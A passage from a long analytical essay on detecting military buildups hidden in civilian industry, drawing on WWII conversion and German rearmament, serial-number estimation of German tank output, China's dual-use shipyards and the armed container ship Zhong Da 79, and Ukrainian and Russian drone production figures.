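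None of these conversions was secret. Senators held hearings on Willow Run's housing and investigated its production problems, and the Russian government showed its shopping-centre factory on television. Governments have hidden rearmament in civilian industry, most famously Germany before 1935. But hiding a mass conversion would have meant keeping tens of thousands of workers and their families quiet, whereas an AI-run firm would have far fewer people who could reveal it.

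A hidden builder would still lack much of what made the American effort work. The government paid for 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. It also decided who got steel, and after Pearl Harbor the car companies pooled their patents and trade secrets. A builder trying to avoid notice has to pay market prices and wait its turn. But it doesn't have to spend 20 months persuading car makers, and it may need only one factory's worth of weapons, while the United States needed enough for a world war. The American dates are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long a small, secret conversion would take, though they are useful for identifying which steps are hard to skip.

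Preparation can bring some of those steps forward. Under a 1938 law, the US Army placed "educational orders", small contracts that paid firms to study a weapon's design, obtain the tools and prove that they could make it. The rifle maker Winchester estimated that one such order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. A car or courier company could do the same in a corner of one building, then store the tools. This would shorten the later switch by a year, and until then outsiders could notice only the small trial.

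Governments may soon make such rehearsals ordinary. In 2025 a US House of Representatives committee proposed spending $131 million on a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a group of commercial factories that would be ready to switch to making arms in a war. Wanek supports the idea but thinks the sum is too small. If many countries did this, a set of missile fixtures in a car-parts warehouse would no longer show that its owner was hiding something. An inspector would have to check whether the factory was on its government's list of reserve manufacturers.

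## Historical record: estimating rearmament inside civilian industry

Between the world wars, Germany did weapons work inside civilian firms, and its neighbours tried to estimate how much. After 1945 the victors could check some of their estimates against German records. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make tanks, armoured cars and similar vehicles, according to a Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School. It also banned submarines, even for commercial use. The submarine ban left no room to argue about purpose, but nobody could have banned lorries or lathes in the same way.

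### Inspectors and milk cans

An Allied commission enforced the terms by collecting details of arms depots and weapons factories and deciding how each factory should switch to purely commercial work. Krupp, Germany's best-known arms maker, turned to padlocks, milk cans, cash registers, rubbish carts, locomotives and cars. In a statement reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*, the firm's head, Gustav Krupp, boasted that these products had duped the "snooping commissions". When Hitler came to power in 1933, Krupp could tell him that the firm was ready to rearm Germany after a short warming-up period. According to the trial record in the Mazal Library, the statement appeared in the company magazine in March 1940, when Krupp had good reason to exaggerate his past loyalty.

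Even if Krupp did not exaggerate, the inspectors had not overlooked a gun factory, because the firm really was making milk cans. It still had engineers who knew how to make guns, but this capacity was latent, and a commission that dealt with weapons and arms factories had little power over it. Krupp also wrote that he could tell only his closest associates why he had chosen certain products, so an inspector could have received honest answers from most of the firm's managers without learning the reasons.

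TribLive's *what arms inspections wrought*, a newspaper column, reports that the German government passed off banned flamethrowers as insect-control equipment and banned range finders as instruments for measuring the height of clouds. An inspector could have tested the first claim by checking how many flamethrowers farmers had ordered. Krupp and the aircraft maker Junkers also did military work at subsidiaries abroad, and the German army trained in Soviet Russia, where the commission had no authority.

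The Allies did see the larger danger, and by 1924 they estimated that Germany would need only a year to produce arms at wartime levels. Nobody can check that estimate directly, because large-scale rearmament began only in 1933, but it then took far longer than a year. Germany had built about 3,500 tanks by the outbreak of war in September 1939, and nearly nine in ten were of the two lightest types. The commission left in 1927. *German Disarmament After World War I* attributes the failure of enforcement partly to German obstruction and partly to Britain's unwillingness to enforce all the military terms.

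### Airliners and tractors

Airliners and bombers need similar wings, engines and factories, and in the early 1930s this worried some governments enough to propose international control of civil aviation. The German air force used the Junkers Ju 52, a real airliner, as a bomber. In 1936 Heinkel presented its He 111 bomber to the public as an airliner. It carried ten passengers, some of them in the space meant for bombs, while the slower Ju 52 carried about 17, so the He 111's high cost per seat was grounds for suspicion. The Dornier Do 17 supposedly began as a fast mail plane, though historians doubt that story. Such disguises mattered less by 1936, because Hitler had announced the existence of his air force in March 1935.

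The army called the tanks it developed in the 1920s "tractors", and it gave the light tank it ordered in the early 1930s the cover name "agricultural tractor". These names disguised the tanks in contracts and correspondence, but not from anyone who saw a turret and a gun, so the army tested its early models at a secret school near Kazan in Soviet Russia. If farm tractor sales had been doubling every year, a few hundred extra chassis in a steelmaker's accounts would have been easy to miss.

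### Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre

Britain set up the Industrial Intelligence Centre in 1931 to study foreign industry. Its head, Desmond Morton, had become convinced in the 1920s that Britain needed to know how readily German and Soviet factories could convert to war work. From 1934 the Centre and the Air Ministry produced joint reports on the German aircraft industry.

Work of this kind relied heavily on estimates of productive capacity. A History Commons summary of a British wartime paper describes how the Ministry of Economic Warfare, which absorbed the Centre in 1939, proposed to make them. The armed services would suggest how large Germany might want each of its forces to be. The ministry would then estimate German productive capacity, subtract the minimum that civilians needed, and judge whether the remainder could maintain forces of that size.

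Subtracting civilian needs from industrial capacity magnifies errors in either estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts capacity at 100 and civilian needs at 70, and each figure could be off by a tenth. The estimate of what is left for war is 30, but the true amount could be anywhere from 13 to 47. The civilian minimum also depends on how much hardship the government is willing to impose, which analysts cannot learn by surveying factories.

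According to the historian Wesley Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy*, British agencies first badly underestimated German rearmament, then wildly overestimated it, and on the eve of war decided, largely on faith, that Britain would win. The low estimates date from the first years of Nazi rule, when German secrecy kept information scarce. British pessimism was deepest between 1936 and 1938. By then Germany had more to gain from looking strong than from hiding its rearmament, and the British air staff was planning for the worst case, a sudden mass bombing campaign that would force Britain to surrender.

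According to Wark (1984), in *British Military and Economic Intelligence*, the army, navy and air departments each studied their German counterparts while the Industrial Intelligence Centre studied industry, and nobody combined the evidence properly. The Chiefs of Staff mostly just collected the details. The Secret Service, short of staff and money, could run few agents abroad, though a good source could be more useful than a survey of factories. In 1934, for example, the French knew the details of a German plan to build about 4,000 aircraft in two years, probably from someone inside the German air ministry.

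By 1939 many outsiders were guessing at Germany's capacity to build military aircraft. *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), an article in a British engineering journal, complained that estimates ran from the extremely cautious to the ridiculous, "usually according to the temperament of the forecaster". *The German Air Force* (1939), in the same issue, noted that Germany treated sending information abroad about its air force as high treason. Overestimating a buildup could also do harm. Claims of German superiority in the air had influenced opinion at the time of the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

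### Counting by serial number

In early 1943 a small group of American analysts in London began to estimate German output from the markings on captured equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains that manufacturers numbered their products to trace defects and supply the right spare parts. The analysts could use the same numbers to estimate how many products had been made.

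The simplest case assumes that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the enemy is equally likely to capture any of them. The blog Just A Car Guy (2022) gives an example in which an army has captured five tanks, numbered 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89. At least 89 tanks must exist, and the question is how many more there are. The analyst has not seen 84 of the numbers below 89. They fall into five gaps, one before each captured tank, with an average length of 16.8. The gap above 89 is probably about as long, so the estimate is 89 + 16.8, or about 106. In general,

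*B* = *M* + *M*/*N* − 1

where *B* is the estimated total, *M* is the highest number captured and *N* is how many tanks the army has captured. The standard error is roughly one part in *N*. Five tanks therefore give an answer good to within about 20 per cent, and a hundred tanks give one good to about 1 per cent. The analyst needs no forecast of how fast the economy is growing.

Real numbering was messier because German tank makers received bands of numbers, and different models never shared the same block of a hundred, so some numbers at the end of a block went unused. The analysts found this out from the last two digits. In their sample of Mark II tanks, 42 per cent of the numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10 per cent in the last. From this they worked out how much of each block the makers had filled. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they ran in one or two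 unbroken series, so the analysts could update an estimate from a single new tank.

The analysts also had to correct for how the Allies had obtained their samples. Aircraft tyres were about 15 per cent of German tyre production but almost 60 per cent of the sample, because many of the sampled tyres came from planes shot down over Britain. Counting aircraft and lorry tyres separately solved the problem.

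The table compares the estimates with the German armaments ministry's records. The German tyre figure is a monthly average for all of 1943.

| Product | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 900,000 to 1,200,000 | 175,500 | 186,100 |
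| Lorries, all of 1942 | about 200,000 | 97,300 | 79,827 |

The conventional estimates were too high in every row, and for tanks they were four to eight times too high. Analysts had projected pre-war figures forward using British or American experience, or had worked out how much equipment known German units should have. Agents and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any estimate of a given plant's output. Ruggles and Brodie say that analysts fell back on what seemed reasonable to them, after two years of propaganda about German invincibility.

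### Where the counts went wrong

Serial numbers gave a poor estimate for the V-1, a flying bomb that Germany launched against London. The analysts used the numbers on parts such as fuel controls to estimate that Germany built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. Actual production was probably no more than 6,000, because factories were making the parts on schedule but had too little sheet metal to assemble the bombs. The analysts knew that their figure did not fit the rate of launches but could not explain why.

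In their first report on the V-2 rocket, Allied analysts estimated that Germany had made at least 670, when it had made 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were experimental models numbered in a separate series, and Germany had used these rockets in tests instead of firing them at England or Belgium. Anyone hiding a stock of robots could cause a similar undercount by numbering it separately and keeping it off the market.

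The count of assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis) was too low by 71 per cent in 1942 and 62 per cent in 1943. The teams collecting numbers in the field had neglected these guns, and one collector was known as "Panther-happy", after the Mark V Panther tank. Another set of estimates, based on the guns themselves, gave the right level of production, but nobody adopted it.

The lorry estimate was 22 per cent too high, and the reason is still uncertain. Ruggles and Brodie suggest that the German total may have included only lorries made directly for the armed forces. If so, the analysts may have counted the lorries correctly without knowing how many were for the armed forces.

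For robots, serial numbers would be most useful alongside sales records. Suppose a manufacturer reports selling a million robots and numbers them in one series. A random sample of 400 serial numbers, perhaps from repair shops and second-hand dealers, would estimate the number built with a standard error of about 2,500. If the factory had built 1,050,000, the extra 50,000 would be easily detectable, even if nobody had seen one of them. The factory could defeat the check by using random numbers or a second series, so a government relying on it would have to require consecutive numbering and inspect for unnumbered machines.

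### Capacity mistaken for production

In the 1950s American intelligence greatly overestimated how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union would build. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, as the story is usually told, ten new M-4 jet bombers flew over the crowd, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. Analysts inferred future output from the capacity of Soviet aircraft factories. Some expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200. From July 1956, photographs from U-2 spy planes showed far fewer bombers on Soviet airfields than the estimates implied. The factories might have been able to build hundreds more, but Soviet leaders chose to spend the money on missiles.

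Judging capacity can work, though. Before the invasion of Normandy in 1944, the Allies had only two captured Panther tanks to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. The highest mould number in a sample of about 20 from one tyre company was 77, so analysts estimated that the company had 80 moulds. They asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could make, subtracted spares, and concluded that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

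That estimate succeeded because the moulds made wheels for only one tank, and because Germany, at war, was using every wheel it could get. American analysts in the 1950s had neither advantage. In a boom, factories would also run at full capacity, but mainly for civilian customers. An estimate based on capacity might then be quite accurate about total output but badly wrong about how much of it was for war.

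Finished weapons can sometimes give a clue to intent. Early in the war, a British assessment noted that the German air force was already larger than aircraft production and pilot training could sustain through a long campaign, which suggested a plan for a short and decisive one. Commercial drones might give a similar clue. A courier firm expects to fly its drones for years, so it orders enough spare batteries and propellers to keep them flying. A firm that bought thousands of drones but few spares might not be planning to use them for deliveries for long.

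### A recovery as cover

Germany after 1933 is the closest historical parallel to a boom that hides a buildup. Its economy grew by roughly 8 per cent a year until 1938 as it recovered from the Depression, and unemployment fell from about 6 million to under half a million. Outsiders could explain new steelworks, building sites and lorries as part of the recovery. According to a Nuremberg trial document on the website PHDN, Krupp's net profit rose from 57 million marks in the year to September 1935 to 97 million in the year to September 1938, after heavy losses before the Nazis came to power. The prosecutors attributed the rise to rearmament, but a locomotive maker coming out of a slump would also have reported better profits.

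The parallel with an AI-driven boom is imperfect because rearmament was a large cause of the German boom. It took roughly a fifth of national output by 1938, and an effort that size was hard to hide for long. A buildup taking the same share would use up nearly three years of growth in an economy expanding by 8 per cent a year, but about four months in one that doubled every year.

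## Case study: China's commercial shipyards and naval strength

China's shipyards are a better test than 1930s Germany of whether outsiders can measure military capacity inside a civilian industry, because nearly all the tonnage they build is merchant ships, mostly for foreign buyers. Some of the yards also build warships for China's navy, the world's largest by number of ships. China does little to hide this, and brokers, satellite companies and naval enthusiasts publish a great deal about the yards. Outsiders would have far less information about an actor trying to hide a buildup.

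### What the 232-to-1 figure counts

*Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023), an article on the defence news site The War Zone, reported figures from a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that circulated online in July 2023. The slide put the capacity of China's shipyards at about 23.25 million gross tons and that of American yards at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to 1. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, which suits merchant ships because they are built to carry things, but it doesn't measure weapons or sensors.

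Many people thought the ratio described warship production. Trevithick himself wrote that Chinese yards were more than 200 times more capable of producing warships and submarines, and Modern Diplomacy (2023) made the same mistake in a headline about combat ships. A US Navy spokesperson told The War Zone that the analysts had used public sources, including commercial shipbuilding data, and had not meant to study China's commercial industry in detail.

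The ratio of Chinese to American shipbuilding output is so large mainly because America has almost stopped building merchant ships. In 2024 Chinese yards produced more than half of the world's commercial tonnage and American yards produced 0.11 per cent, a ratio of over 450 to 1. In 2025 American output was effectively zero, so the ratio had no finite value, although neither navy had changed much. Counting ships instead of tonnage gives a different ratio. According to The Signal (2025), one Chinese company built more than 250 ships in 2024, while the United States built five large merchant vessels, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

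The two countries are far more evenly matched on measures closer to fighting power. The same slide lists 355 Chinese and 296 American warships in 2020. RNA Media, a minor outlet, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London put the Chinese navy's missile firepower at just over half of the American navy's in December 2025.

The slide also gave an estimate of the share of each country's shipbuilding revenue that came from naval work, which is the figure an outsider most wants to know. For China it was over 70 per cent, but Trevithick could not find out how the analysts had calculated it. The state company that builds virtually all of China's modern warships earned only 23 per cent of its revenue from defence in 2023. It also has businesses outside shipbuilding, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

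### How fast the baseline is moving

China's industry ministry measures output in deadweight tons, the weight that ships can carry. In 2025 Chinese yards completed 53.69 million tons, 56 per cent of the world total, and won 69 per cent of new orders, according to News' *China once again tops shipbuilding in 2025* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 alone they completed 58.05 million tons, 63.6 per cent of world output, according to PortNews' *China takes 81.8% of global new ship orders as output jumps 50.7%* (2026).

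Deadweight figures favour yards that build simple, heavy carriers. China's share is smaller but still dominant in compensated gross tonnage, which adjusts for the work each type of ship requires. On that measure, its yards won 74 per cent of orders in the year to September 2026 and held 64 per cent of the world's order book, according to MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026).

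If output kept growing by 50.7 per cent a year, it would double in about 20 months, which is within the range Binder's models give for a robot-run economy. Output grew by only 11.4 per cent in 2025. An analyst who expected the same growth rate in 2026 would have predicted about 43 million tons for the first nine months, but the actual figure was 35 per cent higher.

That error is about 15 million tons. China's four main warship yards launched at least 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, displacing more than 550,000 tons, or about 110,000 a year. The two kinds of ton are not strictly comparable, but the error is more than a hundred times the yearly warship tonnage, so China could double its warship building without visibly changing the national total. The published order figures would not show the increase either, because they leave out warships built at the same yards (The Maritime Executive,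 *Chinese Shipyards Double Their New Order Volume in First Half of 2026*, 2026).

New yards are appearing as well. PortNews' *Global shipbuilding orderbook hits record 172.3m CGT as China faces delivery risks* (2026) reports that 106 yards worldwide have orders for 909 merchant ships of the main types, though they delivered none between 2019 and 2023. Hengli Heavy Industry, a private company in Dalian, China, delivered four ships in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 66 in the first ten months of 2026. It has promised 193 for 2028. Many yards may miss such targets, partly because marine engines are scarce.

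### Sorting 307 shipyards

The most detailed public attempt to separate China's naval yards from its commercial ones is *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. It sorts the 307 Chinese yards active between 2019 and 2024 into four tiers, using S&P Global's ship records, the company-data platform Datenna, satellite images and Chinese-language material, including the yards' own websites. The study centres on the state-owned conglomerate China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC).

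| Tier | Who is in it | Yards | Share of China's commercial tonnage | Foreign buyers' share of the tier's tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 17% | 75% |
| 2 | Other CSSC yards | 23 | 23% | 76% |
| 3 | Yards of other state-owned firms | 46 | 24% | 58% |
| 4 | Private or foreign-owned yards | 226 | 36% | 71% |

The yards in the top two tiers therefore build 40 per cent of the tonnage. The study gives their share of all yards as 15 per cent, but its own table shows 35 out of 307, or about 11 per cent.

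The tiers are based mostly on who owns a yard, which is only a rough guide to how much military work it does. The tier 2 yards are there because CSSC owns them, and the researchers found no direct evidence that they build warships. Tier 4 includes Jianglong, a private yard that reports building vessels for the Chinese coast guard. Some of the evidence came from the yards' own publicity, such as the website of Shanghai Waigaoqiao, a tier 2 yard, which mentions its research for defence bodies. A company hiding a buildup would leave such work off its website and probably choose a private yard.

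Funaiole (2026) updated the national figures in *Charting a New Course*, his July testimony to Congress. He put China's share of world shipbuilding output in 2025 at just over 53 per cent and said the research had found "no practical way to separate" commercial from military activity at many leading yards. He asked Congress to require regular public assessments of which yards build warships. His tier table still covered only 2019 to 2024, so it missed most of Hengli's growth.

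### From merchant ships to naval strength

Commercial and naval ships share docks most obviously at Changxing Island in Shanghai and Longxue Island in Guangzhou. The Taiwanese line Evergreen had ships built beside the Chinese aircraft carrier Fujian. Hudong-Zhonghua, one of the Shanghai warship yards, delivered a giant container ship to the French line CMA CGM in December 2025, eight and a half months early, according to China Daily's *Hudong-Zhonghua achieves annual target after delivering 100th container ship* (2025). A yard that far ahead of schedule may be able to free a dock for the navy without delivering commercial ships late.

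Workers can also move between building warships and merchant ships. By one estimate, which the CSIS researchers consider reliable, an aircraft carrier provides as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. Funaiole accepts, however, that the two kinds of ship differ so much in design and construction that building both may make a yard less efficient.

The effect of foreign money is harder to establish. China exported $165 billion worth of commercial ships between 2019 and 2024, and the CSIS researchers estimate from CSSC's share of production that it earned at least $66 billion of this. Outsiders cannot see how much of that revenue was profit or where the profit went. Funaiole thinks it likely that the sales help to pay for docks and equipment that the navy also uses. This is plausible for any yard that does both commercial and naval work, but naval orders can also keep such yards busy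 when merchant orders are scarce, as CSIS's *Murky Waters* explains.

Foreign firms have also supplied technology. Between 2001 and 2022, Chinese factories built at least 528 marine engines for the navy under licence from a German and a French company. The exports were legal because the engines have civilian uses too. The engines also made the buildup easier to measure. Funaiole cites records of 144 engines for 72 frigates and 66 for 33 destroyers, two to a ship. If China paid the licensor for each engine, anyone with the company's accounts could estimate roughly how many warships were coming. This method stops working once a country designs its own engines, as China is trying to do.

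In 2015 China adopted technical standards that require new civilian ships built for its own merchant fleet to meet military specifications. The standards make the ships quicker to convert for military use, and they also remove a possible sign of naval involvement. A strengthened deck on a ferry might once have suggested that its owner had an arrangement with the navy, but it no longer does if every new ferry must have one.

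The Chinese armed forces already rehearse landings with civilian ferries that vehicles can drive straight onto. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, adds that China modifies many of these ferries for possible military use. Vehicles also drive straight onto car carriers, and Chinese yards took orders for 71 of them in the first nine months of 2026, 97.2 per cent of the world total. Contracting for them rose by 766 per cent. China exports millions of cars a year, so the orders might reflect commercial demand, though they might also alarm someone looking for preparations to invade Taiwan.

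The landing barges that appeared at Longxue in satellite images from January 2025 are easier to interpret than the ferries. They have long extendable ramps, and the CSIS researchers think they are probably for putting troops ashore. Few commercial customers would want them, so their construction would be a warning of a landing in a way that building ferries would not, even though both might be used in it.

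### The armed container ship

On 25 December 2025, photographs appeared online showing missile launchers on the deck of the Zhong Da 79, a small cargo ship in Shanghai. The launchers, radars and a rapid-fire gun were in or on ordinary shipping containers. Rogoway (2025), in *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full Of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges*, counted 60 launch tubes, two-thirds as many as on some American destroyers. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* counted at least 48 and found the ship in satellite images.

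Rogoway wondered whether the ship was a mock-up, and whether it had the computer system needed to make the radars and missiles work together. Covert Shores' *Chinese Q Ship* argues that it was a serious project, because some modules had power and the gun was heavy enough to bend its container. By early January engineers had replaced most of the missile tubes with a truck-mounted catapult for drones (The Maritime Executive, *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters*, 2026). The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing a defence research centre, reports in *Опасный сигнал* (in Russian) that the ship went to sea for trials. Other container-sized weapons have appeared since, and Liu (2026) describes a growing family of them in *Could China’s containerised aircraft launcher reshape rules of modern warfare?*

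As Covert Shores points out, the ship was hardly disguised, because it carried a frigate's radar. The site suggests that the containers were there mainly to make the weapons easy to load. The ship would have looked more ordinary if it had carried only missile containers and received its targeting data from another ship or an aircraft. The site suggests that spreading such systems over many ships would be a greater threat, and that some Chinese container ships could carry more than 200 missiles.

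This conversion required very little shipyard work, because the ship already existed and workers lifted the containers aboard after it had berthed. The scarce items were missiles, launchers and radars, so building ten times as many merchant ships would not produce ten times as many armed ones, though it would let China hide a limited stock of missiles among many more ships.

An observer could have noticed something odd before the photographs appeared. According to The Maritime Executive's *China Has Turned a Small Container Feeder Into an Arsenal Ship*, the vessel spent mid-April to mid-August in a small regional yard and then stayed moored in Shanghai. Covert Shores reports that it arrived in Shanghai only in November. On either account, a cargo ship had carried little for months. But ships also lie idle because of repairs, debts or a shortage of cargo, so idleness alone would not have shown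 that the ship would be armed.

### Forecasting the fleet

The 2023 slide also included a forecast that the Chinese navy would have 396 ships by 2025, 435 by 2030 and 475 by 2035, according to The Trumpet's *China’s Shipbuilding Capacity 232 Times Greater Than America’s*. In early 2025 the navy had a little over 370, according to the EurAsian Times' *Ship Wars*, a news article about the CSIS study. The forecast was about 7 per cent too high, which is much more accurate than Allied estimates of German tank output, some of which were eight times too high.

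The analysts' forecast for 2025 was less accurate than a forecast of no change would have been. China's navy had 355 ships in 2020, and the analysts expected it to add 41. It added about 15, so they were wrong by about 26 ships, compared with about 15 for a forecast of no change. Part of the shortfall may be due to timing, since the 2025 count could be some months old.

Another part of the shortfall may come from how ships are classified. In 2021 China transferred 22 small warships to its coast guard. Adding them back would give about 392 ships, almost exactly what the analysts forecast. However, the slide dates from two years after the transfer, so the analysts may already have allowed for it. An outsider counting China's armed ships would have to include the coast guard in any case.

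US forecasts of the fleet's size in 2030 have since fallen slightly, from the Pentagon's 440 ships to the US Navy's more recent 425. To reach 425, the fleet would have to grow by about 11 ships a year, compared with about three a year between 2020 and 2025, or seven counting the transferred ships. These forecasts are an easy test of outsiders' judgement, because most of the fleet already existed and a large warship spends months in a dock that satellites can photograph. Accurate forecasts would not show that outsiders could notice a fleet that did not exist in 2020.

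### What merchant yards cannot supply

Sceptics doubt that merchant shipyards add much to naval strength. A warship needs radars, missiles and software that work together, and a yard that builds bulk carriers has none of them. Submarine hulls need high-strength steel and specialised welding. A destroyer also needs a few hundred trained crew, compared with about 25 on a large container ship, and shipyards can't supply them. The CSIS researchers accept some of this for tier 3 yards, which lack the necessary equipment and workers with security clearance.

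Chinese yards also dominate simple ships more than complex ones. In the first ten months of 2026, South Korea won 44 of the 76 large gas carriers ordered worldwide. But China won the other 32, up from three in the whole of 2025, according to PortNews' *China overtakes South Korea in October LNG carrier orders* (2026).

The usual reply is that China has already overcome many of these problems at the yards that build its warships. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* reports that about 70 per cent of China's warships were launched after 2010, compared with about a quarter of America's, and that US naval intelligence judged in 2020 that the two countries' ships were increasingly comparable in quality. But those yards took decades to learn the work, so their success does not show that Hengli could start building destroyers next year.

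Much of what a navy needs in a war is simple. Ferries and tankers can carry troops and fuel without a combat system. Damaged warships need docks, and the slide's analysts counted more than 50 in China that could physically hold an aircraft carrier. Replacing a flooded hull section is closer to ordinary shipyard work than repairing a radar, which takes specialists. The United States is short of this kind of capacity. In November 2022, 18 of its 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it. China's merchant yards would therefore help most in a long war, by providing ships to move supplies and returning damaged ships to service. They would do less to produce a surprise fleet of modern destroyers.

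### Signs that would survive a faster boom

Observers still identify individual ships, even while output grows by half in a year. In October 2026, Rogoway identified an unusual new vessel from Guangzhou Shipyard International, a tier 1 yard, as a smaller version of an earlier ship (*Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges*, 2026). He did not need a forecast of how many ships China ought to be building. The table compares the signs that analysts have used.

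| Sign | If every yard grew quickly | If robots and AI also ran the yards |
|---|---|---|
| Warship shapes and fittings in satellite images | Still works, but analysts have more docks to check | Still works, unless the yard builds under a roof |
| Ownership by a known arms maker | Weakens as new private yards open | Fails if the owner on paper has little control |
| Company websites, officials' remarks and photographs | Still works | Weakens, because fewer people see the work |
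| Licensed engines, counted per ship | Still works while there are few suppliers | Fails if the yard makes its own engines |
| A merchant ship that stops sailing | Weakens if a glut leaves many ships idle | Still works if its movements remain public |

Analysts could also check each hull against published orders. Brokers list the merchant ships on order, with the yard and usually the buyer, so a hull in a dock that matches no order needs an explanation. Growth in shipbuilding would not make this check less reliable, because it looks at each ship separately. Faster building would require more frequent satellite images, since a hull that now sits in a dock for months might leave within weeks. The check would fail if whoever was hiding the buildup also controlled a shipping line and ordered the ships through it.

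It would not catch a ship like the Zhong Da 79 either, because that ship began as a cargo vessel. The shape of the hull would not help, since the ship looked like any other coastal freighter until the containers came aboard. An outsider's best chance of detecting such a ship is to find the launchers and missiles while they are still being made.

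## Case study: commercial drones and robots in the Russia–Ukraine war

The main weapon at the front in Ukraine is mostly a consumer product, unlike the missile launchers on the Zhong Da 79, which were recognisably military before they were loaded. Both armies fly small quadcopters developed from camera drones and racing toys. The most common is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from its camera. Drones cause an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW.

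### Output since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had about a dozen armed Turkish drones and a modest number of Ukrainian-made reconnaissance aircraft. *Building the Arsenal*, from the Snake Island Institute, a Kyiv research group, estimates that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones that year and imported 530,000, nearly all from China. The estimated number of Ukrainian drone makers rose from seven in 2022 to 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024.

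Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts Ukrainian drone output at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. President Vladimir Putin said that the Russian army received about 140,000 drones in 2023, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to increase drone production tenfold in 2024, Putin claims* (2024). He put deliveries in 2024 at over 1.5 million, according to the Kremlin's official transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025). The later figures for Russia come from Ukrainian agencies.

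| Year | Ukraine | Who supplied it | Russia | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 made, 530,000 imported | Researchers, customs data | – | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 made | Ukrainian press | 140,000 delivered | Putin |
| 2024 | 2.2 million made | Ukrainian press, OSW | Over 1.5 million delivered | Putin |
| 2025 | 4 to 5 million made | Defence ministry, Vision of Humanity | 2 to 4 million FPV drones | Two Ukrainian agencies |
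| 2026 | 7 to 10 million a year | Defence ministry, president | Over 7 million FPV drones planned | Ukrainian General Staff |

Ukrainian drone production grew about 500-fold between 2022 and 2024, but much of that growth came from assembly moving to Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine still imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China. Counting imports, its drone supply grew roughly fivefold, from about 535,000 to about 2.8 million.

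Ukraine's drone output doubled about every ten months between 2023 and 2025, slightly faster than industrial output does in Binder's model of a robot-run economy. Ukraine did this with human workers, although it was making one simple product and started from very little.

An analyst tracking the value of sales would have seen far slower growth. OSW reports that the value of drones sold by Ukrainian industry roughly tripled, from 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022 to 42.9 billion in 2024. It also reports company revenues of up to 100 billion hryvnias in 2024, more than twice the official sales figure, so even the industry's revenue is uncertain.

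### How far to trust the figures

Almost all of these numbers come from governments at war, and Ukraine often uses its figures to ask for money. In October 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said Ukraine could make 20 million drones in 2026 if its partners paid, according to UNIAN's *Україна зможе виробити 20 мільйонів дронів у 2026 році* (in Ukrainian). Officials also mix capacity with output. In January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. The defence ministry was then planning to make 7 million drones of all kinds, and it repeated that target in April, according to Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026).

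By July, President Volodymyr Zelensky was claiming that Ukraine produced 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The Snake Island Institute had given the same figure as the industry's reported capacity in 2025, so Zelensky may have been describing what factories could make rather than what they were making.

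Judging by later figures, the 7 million plan looks achievable. In October 2026 the defence ministry announced that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The headline is wrong, since 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 per cent. The ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, Kyiv Independent (2025) reported. If those deliveries were spread evenly over the year, the agency had received about 7 million by early October 2026, but the true number is probably lower because output was rising during 2025. The highest recent estimate, 8 to 9 million FPV drones, comes from one serviceman and former member of parliament, quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

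Ukrainian agencies' figures for Russia's FPV drone production in 2025 differ by about a factor of two. In June 2025 the foreign intelligence service said that Russia planned to make 2 million that year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). In 2026 the General Staff said that Russia planned more than 7 million, 3 million more than the year before, RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported. That implies about 4 million in 2025.

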